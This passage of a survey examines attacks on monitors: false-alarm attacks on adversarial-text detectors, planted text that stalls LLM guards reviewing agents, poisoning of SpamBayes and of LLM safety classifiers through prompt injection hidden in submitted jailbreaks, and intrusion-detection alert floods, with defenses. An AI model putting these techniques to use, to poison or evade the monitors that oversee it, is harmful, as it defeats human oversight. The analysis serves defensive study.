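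The attack finds the word that matters most to the classifier by removing words one at a time and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. It then tries inserting words beside that one. If an insertion triggers the detector without changing the classifier's label, the attack keeps it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next most important word. The attacker doesn't need either model's weights, but must be able to submit many texts and see both models' labels and confidence scores. A real website probably wouldn't reveal its detector's scores, so assuming this access favors the attacker.

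Rusert tested three detectors. WDR examines how the classifier's output changes as each word is removed, FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier becomes less confident, and UAPAD adds a small disturbance and checks whether the label changes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each detector lost on texts it should not have flagged, averaged over three classifiers.

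| Texts | WDR | FGWS | UAPAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news stories) | 26 | 48 | 45 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 20 | 71 | 21 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 54 | 70 | 49 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 55 | 60 | 41 |
| Average | 39 | 62 | 39 |

The classifiers became 3 to 8 points more accurate on average, because the attack rejected any word that would have made them wrong. Short texts were the most vulnerable, probably because one added word changes them more. The classifiers sorted news by topic and film reviews by sentiment, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on hate speech or dangerous requests.

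It is also odd to call these alarms false, because the detector is meant to spot texts that an attacker has altered, and an attacker has altered these. Rusert counts the alarms as errors because the alteration does not fool the classifier. That is fair if the detector exists to catch successful evasion, which is probably how a busy moderator would see it. But an operator who wanted to know about any tampering would have reason to value these alerts.

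Rusert also showed three people 120 texts with both models' verdicts and asked them to judge whether an attack was under way. By majority vote, they agreed with the detector on 41% of the RedHerring texts, 67% of texts altered by an ordinary evasion attack and 87% of unaltered texts. So the attack does create disagreement between people and the detector. But the judges also often disagreed with one another, and they were not working through a queue or deciding whether to keep the detector. Their disagreement with the detector over 40 altered texts is therefore only limited evidence that the attack would produce the loss of trust it is meant to cause.

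Rusert proposes a confidence check that uses the detector's result only when the classifier is fairly unsure of its label. Ordinary evasion tends to lower the classifier's confidence while pushing the text toward the wrong label, but RedHerring leaves confidence high. With the cutoff at about 0.9, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring versions of the news stories rose from 35% to 83%, and WDR improved somewhat less.

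With the check, FGWS also caught fewer real evasion attempts on the same news stories, 88.9% instead of 96.8%. The share it missed more than tripled, from 3.2% to 11.1%, though Rusert calls the drop in detection slight. An evader who learned about the check would also know to aim for text that makes the classifier confidently wrong.

Retraining did not solve the problem either. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring texts and then attacked the new version. Its accuracy on attacked film reviews rose by only 5 to 9 points and stayed below 17%. Retraining had worked much better for Lowd and Meek's spam filters.

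### Tying up the guard itself

Some guards are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers use them to check AI agents, which must wait for approval before each action. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that lengthens this wait. The attacker plants text where an agent will read it, such as in a web page or code repository. The text imitates the structure of a safety analysis, and the guard treats it as part of its own task and works through it at enormous length. Earlier attacks that used puzzles to distract a model lengthened a guard's reasoning by at most 20%, because the guard inspected the puzzles without trying to solve them.

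The attacker can practice on an open guard model and needs no access to the target guard. Text developed this way made eight guard models reason 13 to 63 times as long as usual. In a system where several agents shared a guard, one check took more than 12 minutes, and agents that had never encountered the planted text waited about two minutes for their turn. The attack therefore harms the agent's user and anyone else who depends on the same guard.

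Some of the attacks also produced ordinary false alarms. A coding agent's built-in risk check, which had rated no action as high-risk before the attack, began rating normal development work as medium or high risk.

A time limit on reviews is the natural remedy, but the operator must decide whether to block or allow actions still under review when time runs out. Zhou and colleagues had an agent attempt ten shopping tasks on a test website. It completed five without the attack and four with it. With a 30-second limit that blocked any action still under review, it completed three, and the guard blocked 34 of 55 actions. When the limit allowed such actions instead, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it entered payment details and placed an order while ten checks timed out. With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be chance. The unreviewed payment matters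 more, because an attack on the guard's availability had the same effect as evasion.

Zhou and colleagues argue that more capable guards are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully, but their results are mixed. In the web test, the attack slowed a guard based on GPT-4o-mini about 28-fold but one based on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 only about 7-fold. Several of the models tested were also old by 2026, so it is unclear how today's best models would do.

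### Blocking users and flooding reviewers

Most of these experiments measure blocking or errors, such as the share of requests refused, robots stopped or texts wrongly flagged. Few measure the effect on reviewers. Steinberg and Gal suggest that false alerts from robots could teach human operators to ignore them, but no operators took part in their simulation. Rusert's results with human judges show that people may side with the classifier against the detector, but not how much time they lose or what they miss afterward. Zhou and colleagues measure exhausted review capacity, but their reviewer is a machine.

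All six attacks ran on test systems or public datasets, not on a live service with real users. The success rates therefore measure how often an attack works once the content reaches the monitor, but not how often the content would get there or how soon the operator would notice.

Depending on how a service handles alerts, the same content can cause wrongful blocking or flood reviewers with false alarms, and the damage can be very different. Take the earlier example of a chatbot service with about 1,090 alerts a day, 90 of them real, and reviewers who can handle 1,200. Suppose 500 users a day unknowingly upload altered photos, and 80% of the photos trigger the guard. If the service blocks automatically, 400 people get a wrongful refusal. This annoys them but affects only 0.04% of conversations.

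If the service instead sends alerts to reviewers, the reviewers now have about 1,490 alerts and must leave 290 unread. If they choose at random which alerts to read, they will miss about 18 of the 90 real cases. If an evader's conversation is among those 18, somebody else's false-alarm attack has helped it escape review.

An attacker who only wants to flood the reviewers can send 400 harmless but alarming requests directly, spread over enough accounts to avoid limits. The attacker doesn't need to hide an alteration from the public, guess what strangers will ask or break into anyone's computer, so in this respect flooding is easier than the laboratory attacks on users.

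These experiments mostly don't address the particular difficulties of flooding a monitor with false alarms. If all the bait contains the same string, a reviewer who recognizes it once can dismiss the rest together. Varied bait takes longer to clear. Zhou and colleagues produced new versions of their planted text for coding agents at about seven cents each, so 400 different items would cost $28. If a reviewer spent just one minute on each item, clearing them would take almost seven hours. The cost estimate is only a rough guide, because their text was designed to delay a guard rather than occupy a person.

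## Corrupting the data from which a monitor learns

Poisoning changes the monitor itself, which the attacks described so far mostly leave unchanged. An attacker who corrupts the training data alters how the monitor treats everyone's content, and the damage lasts until someone notices and retrains the monitor on clean data.

Monitors can be poisoned because they have to learn from data that outsiders supply. Lowd and Meek's spam filters recovered from good-word attacks only by retraining on examples of those attacks, which come from attackers. Spam filters also learn from users who press "spam" or "not spam", and AI monitors learn from jailbreaks that got past them. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes an experimental chatbot defense that crawls the web for jailbreak prompts and community write-ups. When the defense also added the attacks it had missed to its knowledge base, its average detection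 rate reached 80% after 90 hostile prompts. A similar number of prompts could presumably mislead a monitor that learns this quickly.

Whether corrupted training data causes false alarms or makes evasion easier depends mainly on its labels. A monitor that learns harmless material as harmful will raise more false alarms, while one that learns harmful material as harmless will be easier to evade. Newer work on AI monitors shows that an attacker can cause both errors even when all of their submissions are labelled harmful. In the best-known attacks on SpamBayes, such an attacker caused more or less only false alarms.

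### How SpamBayes scores a word

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the filter always learns the attacker's emails as spam. The spam label is realistic because an honest person sorting the emails by hand would choose it too.

For each word *w*, the filter calculates a raw spam score:

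P(*w*) = *s* / (*s* + *h*)

Here *s* is the share of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and *h* is the share of legitimate emails that do. A word scores 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0 if it occurs only in legitimate mail. The filter then moves the scores of rare words toward a default value, so that one or two occurrences have little effect.

SpamBayes gives a message a score between 0 and 1 by combining the scores of up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from the neutral 0.5. The two thresholds it uses to classify the message are 0.15 and 0.9 by default.

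Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam emails and 5,000 legitimate ones. A common office word appears in 200 legitimate emails and 20 spam emails, and a technical term appears in 10 legitimate emails and 1 spam email. Both have a raw score of 0.09. The attacker now sends 101 emails containing both words, and the filter learns them as spam. The office word's score rises to 0.37 and the technical term's to 0.91. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt because the training set contains few examples of them, and ordinary business mail is full of names and jargon that are rare elsewhere.

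### The dictionary attack

An attacker who doesn't know which words the victim's correspondents use can put an entire dictionary into each email. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When they added 101 such emails, about 1% of the training set, to 10,000 ordinary ones, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

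Barreno and colleagues later published fuller results for smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails, with the attacker again controlling 1% of them. The "every useful word" row shows an idealized attack that no real attacker could fully carry out.

| Attack | Legitimate mail accepted | Legitimate mail "unsure" | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Spam labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
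| English dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every useful word | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The last column shows that the poisoned filter caught more spam than the clean one, so an operator who tracked only the true positive rate would think the filter had improved.

The spammer still gains if people switch the filter off because they keep losing legitimate mail. Nelson and colleagues add that those who leave it on will have to search the spam folder for missing mail, so they will see the advertisements too. Either way, the spammer doesn't have to disguise the spam. Nelson and colleagues did not study real users, so they are assuming people would react this way, but the assumption seems safe when half the legitimate mail fails to reach the inbox.

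Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment at Dalhousie University in which researchers added common English words to spam. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size, because an email containing a whole dictionary is enormous. Nelson and colleagues concede that when the Usenet attack made up 2% of messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together. In a post to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many words the filter learns from each message. He added that researchers had described a very similar attack four years earlier, and that he had not seen spammers use it since.

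Mason's limit looks like a good one. If the filter learned at most 1,000 words per message, an attacker would need 90 emails to deliver the Usenet list once and about 9,000 to deliver it 101 times. The limit would do little against an attacker who wants to block one particular email, though, because that attack takes far fewer words.

### Blocking one particular email

Nelson and colleagues call this the focused attack. In their example, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving rival bids, so the contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rivals' names, products and employees. Once the customer's filter has learned from this spam, it treats a genuine bid containing the same words as suspicious.

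The attacker needs to guess only part of the email. In Barreno and colleagues' tests, again with 1% of the training set, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words kept 70% of the targeted emails from being accepted as legitimate. Guessing half the words raised this to 94%. Most of those emails ended up as "unsure" rather than spam, so a victim who checked that folder would still find them. When the attacker guessed 90% of the words, 79% went to spam.

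Guessing only some of the words works because the words in the attack emails become much more suspicious, while the words the attacker missed become only slightly less suspicious.

### Two defenses and their side effects

Nelson and colleagues first tried a defense called Reject On Negative Impact. Before learning from a new message, the system trains two small filters, one with the message and one without it, and compares them on correctly labeled emails. It repeats this with several samples of mail. If adding the message causes unusually many errors, the system leaves it out of the training set.

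This defense worked perfectly against dictionary attacks, both in a small first test and in Barreno and colleagues' larger one. With the attack emails removed, the filter accepted 95% of legitimate mail and caught 87% of spam. The defense also removed about 3% of ordinary training messages, but this did little harm. The filter accepted slightly less legitimate mail than it did with no attack and no defense, but it caught more spam, perhaps because some of the rejected messages had made it less accurate.

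The defense mostly failed against focused attacks. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and only 25% when the attacker knew them all. This is probably because a focused attack makes the filter misjudge an email that has not arrived yet, and the known emails used for the comparison include little like it.

Barreno and colleagues mention two more drawbacks of the defense. Testing every message made training about a hundred times slower, although they had not tried to optimize it. The defense might also reject correctly labelled examples of a new kind of spam, if that spam resembles legitimate mail more than it resembles older spam. They could not say how often this would happen. When it did, a defense against false alarms would help evaders, because the filter would be slower to learn to recognize their new spam.

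The second defense moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher. Nelson and colleagues therefore trained the filter on half the data, scored the other half, and chose new thresholds that best separated the two.

The filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount as "unsure". But it also labelled almost all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled just 1% of the training set, so somebody still had to sort that mail. A monitor that sent its "unsure" cases to human reviewers would have stopped blocking innocent people, but it would have left the reviewers with nearly all of its work.

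### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

An attacker who can supply labels as well as content can evade a monitor more easily. Nelson and colleagues expected that attack emails labelled as legitimate would let an attacker get spam into the inbox, and *Misleading Learners*, a follow-up on SpamBayes, demonstrates such an attack.

Webmail users supply many of the labels. Bursztein reports that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four such large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018. These campaigns show that attackers do try to poison real monitors when a feedback button makes it easy, even if Mason's spammers had no use for dictionaries.

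Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The service can cap the number of reports it uses from each user for training, or give each further report from the same user less weight. These limits stop a few busy accounts from dominating, but they are weaker against an attacker with many accounts. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where spammers used bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. Their method found 1.1 million accounts that had probably been compromised, which could cast 1.1 million false votes even with a cap of one vote each.

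Grouping the accounts revealed them, so a service can look for coordinated voting as well as individuals who vote too much. The detector had a false positive rate of 0.17% and was nearly ten times as effective as earlier grouping methods.

Bursztein's other two recommendations concern the new classifier rather than the reports. Before releasing it, the operator should run it alongside the old one on the same traffic and see how much their decisions differ. The new classifier should also pass a fixed test set of known attacks and normal content, which he calls a golden dataset. Outsiders cannot change this set by sending more reports, so it should reveal any large drop in performance. Bursztein gives no figures for how well these measures worked at Gmail.

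A fixed test set has the same weakness as Reject On Negative Impact. It will catch a poisoned monitor that fails on ordinary content in general, but it may miss an attack on one narrow subject unless it covers that subject. People can also use false reports to get legitimate users punished, which is a separate content moderation problem.

### From a few caught jailbreaks to thousands of examples

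New jailbreaks are too rare to provide much training data for AI monitors. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes having a language model write many variants of each jailbreak the operator catches. The operator then trains the monitor on the originals, the variants and a set of harmless prompts. According to *Rapid Poison*, Anthropic has adopted this approach in the safeguards for its more dangerous models, and OpenAI has proposed something similar.

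*Rapid Poison* tests what happens when an attacker plants some of the jailbreaks used to update a monitor. The researchers assume the attacker can supply only a small share of these jailbreaks and cannot touch the harmless examples or change any labels. Each submission must also be a real jailbreak, or the operator would have no reason to collect it.

The attacker hides additional instructions in the jailbreak, a technique known as prompt injection. These instructions take effect only when a model is asked to write variants, so the submission behaves like any other jailbreak when the operator tests it. An automated judge rated 97% of the poisoned submissions as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary ones. But the model asked to write variants produces harmless text of the attacker's choosing instead. The update process labels that text as unsafe and trains the monitor on it.

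In the experiments, the researchers generated 3,000 variants from 900 jailbreaks and added 3,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Each jailbreak produced 3.3 training examples on average, so 18 poisoned jailbreaks could contribute about 60, or 1% of the 6,000. The true share was somewhat lower because the hidden instructions did not always work. The researchers warn in the paper's closing remarks that one submission can become hundreds of examples. That doesn't match these experiments, but it could happen if an operator has caught only a few jailbreaks and copies each many times.

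The monitor was the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4. The table shows how often it flagged harmless questions after 1% poisoning.

| What the attacker targeted | Flagged when it matched the target | Flagged when it was similar |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice format | 100% | 0–23% in other formats |
| JSON, a common data format | 100% | 0–8% in other formats |
| Professional law | 98–100% | 8–28% in international law |
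| Questions mentioning ChatGPT | 98% | 19% if they mentioned Claude |

Without poisoning, the false positive rate on the different formats was about zero. Some subjects were harder to target, and the rate for high-school biology reached only 47%.

The researchers also tried to make the monitor flag harmless questions in general, much as the dictionary attack did with email. The introduction gives a false positive rate of up to 88% with 1% poisoning, but the caption to the detailed results gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoning. Even the lower rates would make the monitor unusable, but it's unclear how to reconcile the figures, so the effect on general traffic is less certain than the effect on narrow targets.

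Narrow attacks may be more dangerous because the operator is less likely to notice them. They can also cause a flood of alerts without the attacker sending any bait. In the earlier example of a service with a million conversations a day, suppose 0.5% are about law. A monitor that flags 98% of these adds about 4,900 false alerts to the usual 1,090 alerts. Reviewers who can handle 1,200 will read a fifth of the total. If they choose at random, they will miss about 72 of the 90 harmful conversations that the monitor flagged. All the additional alerts come from honest users, so suspending accounts would make things worse.

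*Rapid Poison* also notes that an operator who gets too many false positives may raise the threshold, which lets more jailbreaks through. The paper doesn't measure this. The sequence is the same as with SpamBayes, except that the operator loosens the monitor instead of switching it off.

### Making the monitor miss harm

The second attack in *Rapid Poison* is more surprising because it makes the monitor let harmful requests through, even though the attacker still contributes only examples that the monitor learns to treat as unsafe.

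In the Omission Attack, the attacker picks a concept, such as the Harry Potter books, and finds ordinary chatbot prompts that mention it. They remove every mention and, as before, use hidden instructions to get the edited prompts into the training data as unsafe examples. The data then contains unsafe examples that look like normal prompts but never mention the concept, while the few normal prompts that do mention it are labelled safe. The monitor apparently learns to treat the concept as a sign of safety, so it will probably accept a harmful request if the attacker adds the concept to it.

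With 1% poisoning, the monitor missed 96% of plainly harmful requests when the attacker used a concept related to image-generation tools. It missed 98% when the attacker used different wording absent from the poisoned data, so it had learned more than a fixed phrase. When the concept was Harry Potter, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for a monitor trained on clean data, even though at most three of the harmless training conversations mentioned the books.

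The attack was less reliable on requests already disguised as jailbreaks. The Harry Potter version got 55% of one type of these requests past the monitor when a language model worked the references into the story. Simply inserting the characters' names got 15% past.

SpamBayes shows a weak version of the same effect. Learning more spam that lacks a word makes the word look slightly more legitimate, but the change is far too small to help a spammer. A modern guard model can apparently learn a strong signal from such an absence. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, with some evidence from the model's internal representations. In the later layers, adding the concept to harmful requests moved their representations toward those of harmless requests, while adding random text of the same length did not.

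Defenders therefore need to do more than control the labels. The Omission Attack works even when outsiders may contribute only examples of attacks, a rule that would seem to risk nothing worse than too much caution.

### Protecting the update process

*Rapid Poison* tests two defenses, both aimed at the hidden instructions. In the first, a language model inspects each submission before another model writes variants of it. The inspecting model missed 10.3% of poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. It missed 24% in the attack on coding questions.

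Removing the hidden instructions worked badly. Of the cases the inspector caught, removal deleted the whole submission in 35% and left traces of the instructions in 56%. Discarding flagged submissions seems simpler, and it would lose only about 4% of the clean ones. An attacker who needed 18 malicious submissions to get through would then have to send about 175, which would be conspicuous among 900. But the paper doesn't test whether fewer than 18 would be enough.

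The second defense replaces the variant-writing model with Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. SecAlign did not follow the hidden instructions, and the false positive rate on law questions fell from 98% to zero. The researchers tested this defense only against the law attack, using instructions that had not been adapted to SecAlign. They predict that automated attacks will eventually find instructions that work on any model. Other researchers have broken SecAlign, so this prediction may be right.

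Submissions with hidden instructions raised the false positive rate on questions about a company's chatbot to 98%, while submissions that only mentioned the chatbot raised it to between 6% and 9.5%. The most serious results therefore depend on a weakness in one step of the process.

The paper therefore seems to overstate its broader conclusion that a rapid-response system cannot combine fast adaptation, good generalization and resistance to poisoning. SecAlign stopped the one attack it faced without obviously slowing the process. The researchers suspect that a specialized model would write less useful variants, which would support their conclusion, but they report no measurements of this.

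People can also check what enters the training data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor has been updating this way since April 2026. When a new type of attack gets through, Sangfor's security staff confirm it and prepare at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training examples, and an updated guard is ready within 16 to 24 hours. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work for Sangfor, say they deliberately keep the human step because it makes the process hard to poison, but they offer no poisoning experiment to support this.

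About half the new training examples are harmless. When an update covers a new disguise, these include harmless requests written in the same style, so the guard learns that the style alone is not a sign of harm. This should also make format-based poisoning harder, because the harmless examples would contradict the false lesson that the format signals harm. They matter even without an attacker, since in one test of role-play prompts the guard wrongly blocked 67% of harmless requests before its update and under 2% afterward.

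Sangfor also tests each new version on the threats from earlier rounds and normally holds it back if its score on any of them drops by more than five points. Each version starts from the same base model, so the company can discard a bad update completely. Like Gmail's fixed test set, the check measures performance only on the subjects it includes.

The human step depends on the reliability of the staff who do it, and outsiders can affect their workload. Sangfor's system also looks for conversations unlike anything in the training data and sends any cluster of at least 30 to the same staff, who decide whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in how people use the service, or noise. An attacker could take up the time of the staff who guard the training data by sending many clusters of strange but harmless conversations, even if none of those conversations entered the data.

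## Alert floods in intrusion detection and other security alarms

Attackers had reasons to overload monitors long before AI guards existed. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied both evasion and overload as ways to defeat the same network sensors.

These sensors copy packets, the small pieces that make up network traffic, then reassemble them and search the result for signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks. To do this correctly, a sensor has to predict how the receiving computer will handle each packet, and an attacker can exploit any mismatch. The attacker can add junk packets that the sensor accepts but the computer discards, so that the attack no longer matches its signature. The attacker can also hide crucial parts of the attack in packets that the sensor discards but the computer accepts. Making the sensor stricter therefore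 prevents the first kind of attack but makes the second easier.

Ptacek and Newsham ran up to 27 tests on each of four popular products. All four missed a well-known attack on web servers when its packets arrived in fragments. None of the tests measured overload, so the paper's claims about it are based on how sensors work. A sensor has to follow the traffic of every computer on the network, so it tends to run out of processing power or memory before they do. It also "fails open", meaning that the network keeps running without it, so an attacker who overloads it can carry on unobserved. The AI guard that let a payment through unreviewed because of its time limit failed in the same way.

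Some sensors also block the apparent source of an attack, which makes them vulnerable to the forged-address trick that Barreno and colleagues later described. Ptacek and Newsham suggest a list of machines that the sensor never blocks. This defense against false alarms helps evaders, though, because, as they point out, an attacker who forges an address on the list won't be blocked.

### Turning signatures into false alarms

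Snort, a free intrusion detector, has public signatures, so anyone can look up what sets it off. In early 2001, a programmer using the name Coretez Giovanni wrote a tool called Stick that exploited this. In *Fun with Packets*, Giovanni describes the target as "the human processes that support intrusion detection" rather than the network. Giovanni argues that organizations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms, so an attacker who can raise the load at will makes their staffing plans useless.

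Stick translates each Snort signature into a small piece of code that produces a matching packet. It runs these pieces in random order and gives the packets random source addresses. The packets don't belong to any real connection. According to a mailing-list post by Stick's author, *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), the tool caused about 250 alarms a second. Snort used all of its computer's processing power and began to drop packets, while RealSecure, a commercial detector, stopped working after two seconds.

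A similar tool, Snot, also reads Snort's signature files. Arndt (2004), in *RE: Test scripts for NIDS*, quotes its documentation, which says that Snot randomizes everything a signature doesn't specify. This makes it harder to write a rule that recognizes Snot's own packets. The documentation also suggests using the tool to keep monitoring staff busy.

The FBI's internet crime division issued a warning about Stick in March 2001. LinuxSecurity's *Stick causes an anti-hacking panic* reports that some people dismissed the warning as bureaucratic panic, because Giovanni had promised not to release the tool for months and was already helping security companies prepare for it.

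Researchers at Illinois State University had been working on the same idea since autumn 2000. In *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, Patton, Yurcik and Doss call it "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. Their tool reproduced almost all the signatures in the 25 or so Snort rule sets they tested, enough to trigger several hundred different alarms. They thought competent administrators would recognize a flood from Stick, and worried more about a few carefully chosen false alarms. An attacker could use these to make one organization appear to be attacking another, or to cast doubt on everything in the detector's logs. The researchers showed that their tool could trigger the alarms, but did not test whether analysts would believe them.

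Many vendors kept their signatures secret, which seems an obvious remedy for evasion and alert flooding. In *Reverse Engineering of Network Signatures*, Mutz, Kruegel and colleagues explain why both attacks are possible. A signature rarely matches all the traffic that carries out an attack and nothing else. Attacks that it misses are evasions, and matches that aren't attacks are false alarms. Narrowing a signature removes some false alarms but may make evasion easier.

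Mutz and colleagues traced the instructions that RealSecure executed as it processed packets, worked out what triggered an alert, and produced a version of an attack that it missed. They conclude that secrecy gives only limited protection against either evasion or false-alarm flooding. Their case study demonstrated only evasion, but knowing what triggers an alert would also help someone who wanted to cause false alarms.

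### Where a flood does its damage

Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, identify three places where an alert flood can do damage: the sensor's storage, its capacity to send alerts, and the analyst who reads them. Their data, a recording of a real flood from a hacking contest at the Defcon conference, show the scale of each problem.

The flood produced about 300,000 alerts and 475 megabytes of logs in roughly 80 seconds. At that rate, a sensor would write about 500 gigabytes a day, and it could record nothing more once its disk was full.

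A sensor can also fail because it cannot send alerts fast enough. Tedesco and Aickelin found that Snort's logging did needless work in at least two places. They think it understandable that designers neglected alert speed, because engineers usually optimize software for the most common case and alerts are normally rare.

The analyst is the hardest part of an intrusion detection system to protect from a flood of alerts. An organization can buy a faster sensor, but it can hardly hire enough analysts to keep up. Reviewing 300,000 alerts at one minute each would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

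Which part of the monitoring process fails first affects how much an investigator can find out later. If only the analyst is overloaded, the alert about the real intrusion still exists and somebody may find it the following week. But that alert may not exist if the disk is full or the sensor is dropping packets.

### How a real intrusion hides

The simplest way to hide an attack is among many false alarms. Stick could generate 60,000 alarms in four minutes, and Giovanni asks how anyone would find one real attack among them. An analyst who checked 1,200 at random would have a 2% chance of finding it. Sorting by type or source doesn't necessarily help, since the flood can include the type of alert that the real attack will trigger, and random source addresses make the intruder's address less conspicuous.

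Patton and colleagues also describe a quieter method, which they call target conditioning. The attacker repeatedly triggers one alarm with harmless traffic. The administrator investigates, finds nothing wrong and eventually marks the activity as a false positive. The attacker then uses that activity to carry out a real attack. This takes so few alerts that the administrator can review them all. It is probably the more dangerous method, because the administrator has good reason to ignore the alarm.

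Something similar can happen automatically in detectors that flag unusual activity. Giovanni notes that if an attacker repeats an odd event often enough, the detector starts to rate it as normal, and the real attack can follow. This form of poisoning requires no access to labels.

An attacker can also hide their goal by triggering an alert that is correct but misleading. In Giovanni's example, an intruder wants to find computers infected with a particular remote-control program. The intruder mixes probes for that program with many unrelated ones, so the sensor reports a general scan, which is common and rarely urgent. Responders who trust that description won't look for the infected computers.

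### Making each false alert more expensive

Stick and Snot worked because early versions of Snort examined each packet by itself. Most internet traffic uses the TCP protocol, in which two computers exchange three short messages, called a handshake, before sending any data. Tedesco and Aickelin compare this to dialing a number and waiting for an answer. Stick could skip the handshake and still set off an alarm.

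In June 2001, Snort's author, Martin Roesch, announced a fix in a message quoted in *RE: Stream4 and other stuff* (Nilsen, 2001). A new module, stream4, tracked connections. With the right setting, Snort raised TCP alerts only if both computers had taken part in the connection, and it ignored all TCP packets from Stick and Snot. The setting was off by default in that test version.

With connection tracking, triggering a false alert takes at least three packets instead of one, and a computer on the monitored network has to answer. Random source addresses also stop being useful, because the answer goes to the forged address instead of the attacker. The attacker generally has to use real addresses, which the defender can block.

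Tracking connections takes memory, however. Stream4 used at most 8 megabytes by default and discarded inactive connections when it reached that limit. Ptacek and Newsham had already described an attacker who opens masses of meaningless connections until the sensor discards its record of the important one. Stream4 resumed tracking a discarded connection if more traffic arrived on it, but an attack that spanned the gap in tracking might still escape detection.

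The fix also left other protocols exposed. In *Re: Snort signature packet generator* (2004), Roesch told a researcher who wanted to trigger Snort that blasting packets at it no longer worked so well for TCP. He suggested using UDP and ICMP, which have no handshake, or running real attacks. A flooder could likewise send real attacks to machines that are not vulnerable to them. That takes more work than running Stick, but an analyst will also need longer to dismiss the alerts.

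### Token buckets and attack graphs

Tedesco and Aickelin's defense limits how many alerts get through, however the attacker produces them. It uses a token bucket, a standard method of controlling the flow of data. Tokens drop into a bucket at a fixed rate *r*, and the bucket holds at most *b* of them. Each alert uses up one token, and the filter holds back any alert that arrives when the bucket is empty. In *t* seconds, the filter therefore passes at most:

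*b* + *r* × *t*

With the settings they chose, *b* = 20 and *r* = 2 per second, one filter would pass at most 180 alerts in 80 seconds. A short burst gets through in full because the bucket fills during quiet periods.

A single filter for all alerts would be dangerous. The contest flood produced about 3,800 alerts a second, so a real alert during it would have had roughly a 1 in 1,900 chance of getting a token. The flood would then hide the intrusion better than it would with no filter, because the analyst could not find a dropped alert even with unlimited time.

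Tedesco and Aickelin therefore use many filters and arrange them with an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a particular network. If an intruder can reach a company's database only by first taking over its web server, the graph has a point for each of the two attacks and a link between them. Software builds the graph from a scan of the network's weaknesses.

The defense then works as follows:

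1. The sensor raises an alert, and the software matches it to a point in the graph.
2. Each point has its own token bucket, so a flood of alerts about the web server cannot use up the tokens for the database.
3. If the bucket is empty, the software adds the alert to a counter instead of recording it separately. The analyst later sees one alert and the number of repeats.
4. The software checks whether earlier alerts match the steps that lead to this point. If they do, it shows the analyst the whole sequence.
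5. Alerts that match no point in the graph go through a separate bucket for each signature.

The software keeps only the latest alert for each point, so a flood cannot push older steps of an attack out of its memory.

Tedesco and Aickelin tested the defense by replaying the Defcon recording through a detector called Firestorm. In *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013), they tested a simpler version, apparently on the same recording. This version had no attack graph and used one bucket for all alerts about fragmented packets.

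| Version | Alerts without filter | Alerts with filter | Log size without filter | Log size with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckets with attack graph | 300,741 | 696 | 475 MB | 1.1 MB |
| One bucket, no graph | 300,299 | 109 | 472 MB | 0.17 MB |

The first version cut the number of alerts by 99.8%, and the detector finished about 30% sooner. An analyst could plausibly read 696 alerts in a day or two. For the simpler version, Tedesco and Aickelin calculated that the detector could also store the exact time of every repeat in 0.75 megabytes, if the alerts were otherwise identical.

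The test doesn't show whether the filter keeps the right alerts. In a companion paper, *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008), Tedesco and Aickelin acknowledge that the recording contains no multi-step attacks, so they added points to the graph by hand for each computer under attack. Because there were no real intrusions to find, they could not measure how many intrusions the filter would miss. They also call their settings "rather arbitrary".

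The recorded flood was also repetitive, which suits this defense. Stick would be much harder to filter. If it spread its 250 alarms a second over 500 signatures, each signature's bucket would receive one alert every two seconds, well below its limit, and the filter would pass the whole flood. An overall limit would stop this but might again discard the real alert. Connection tracking would have to remove most of Stick's packets first, so the token bucket works better with connection tracking than alone. Operators of AI monitors can also limit alerts by account, which raises similar problems.

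### Flooding people instead of sensors

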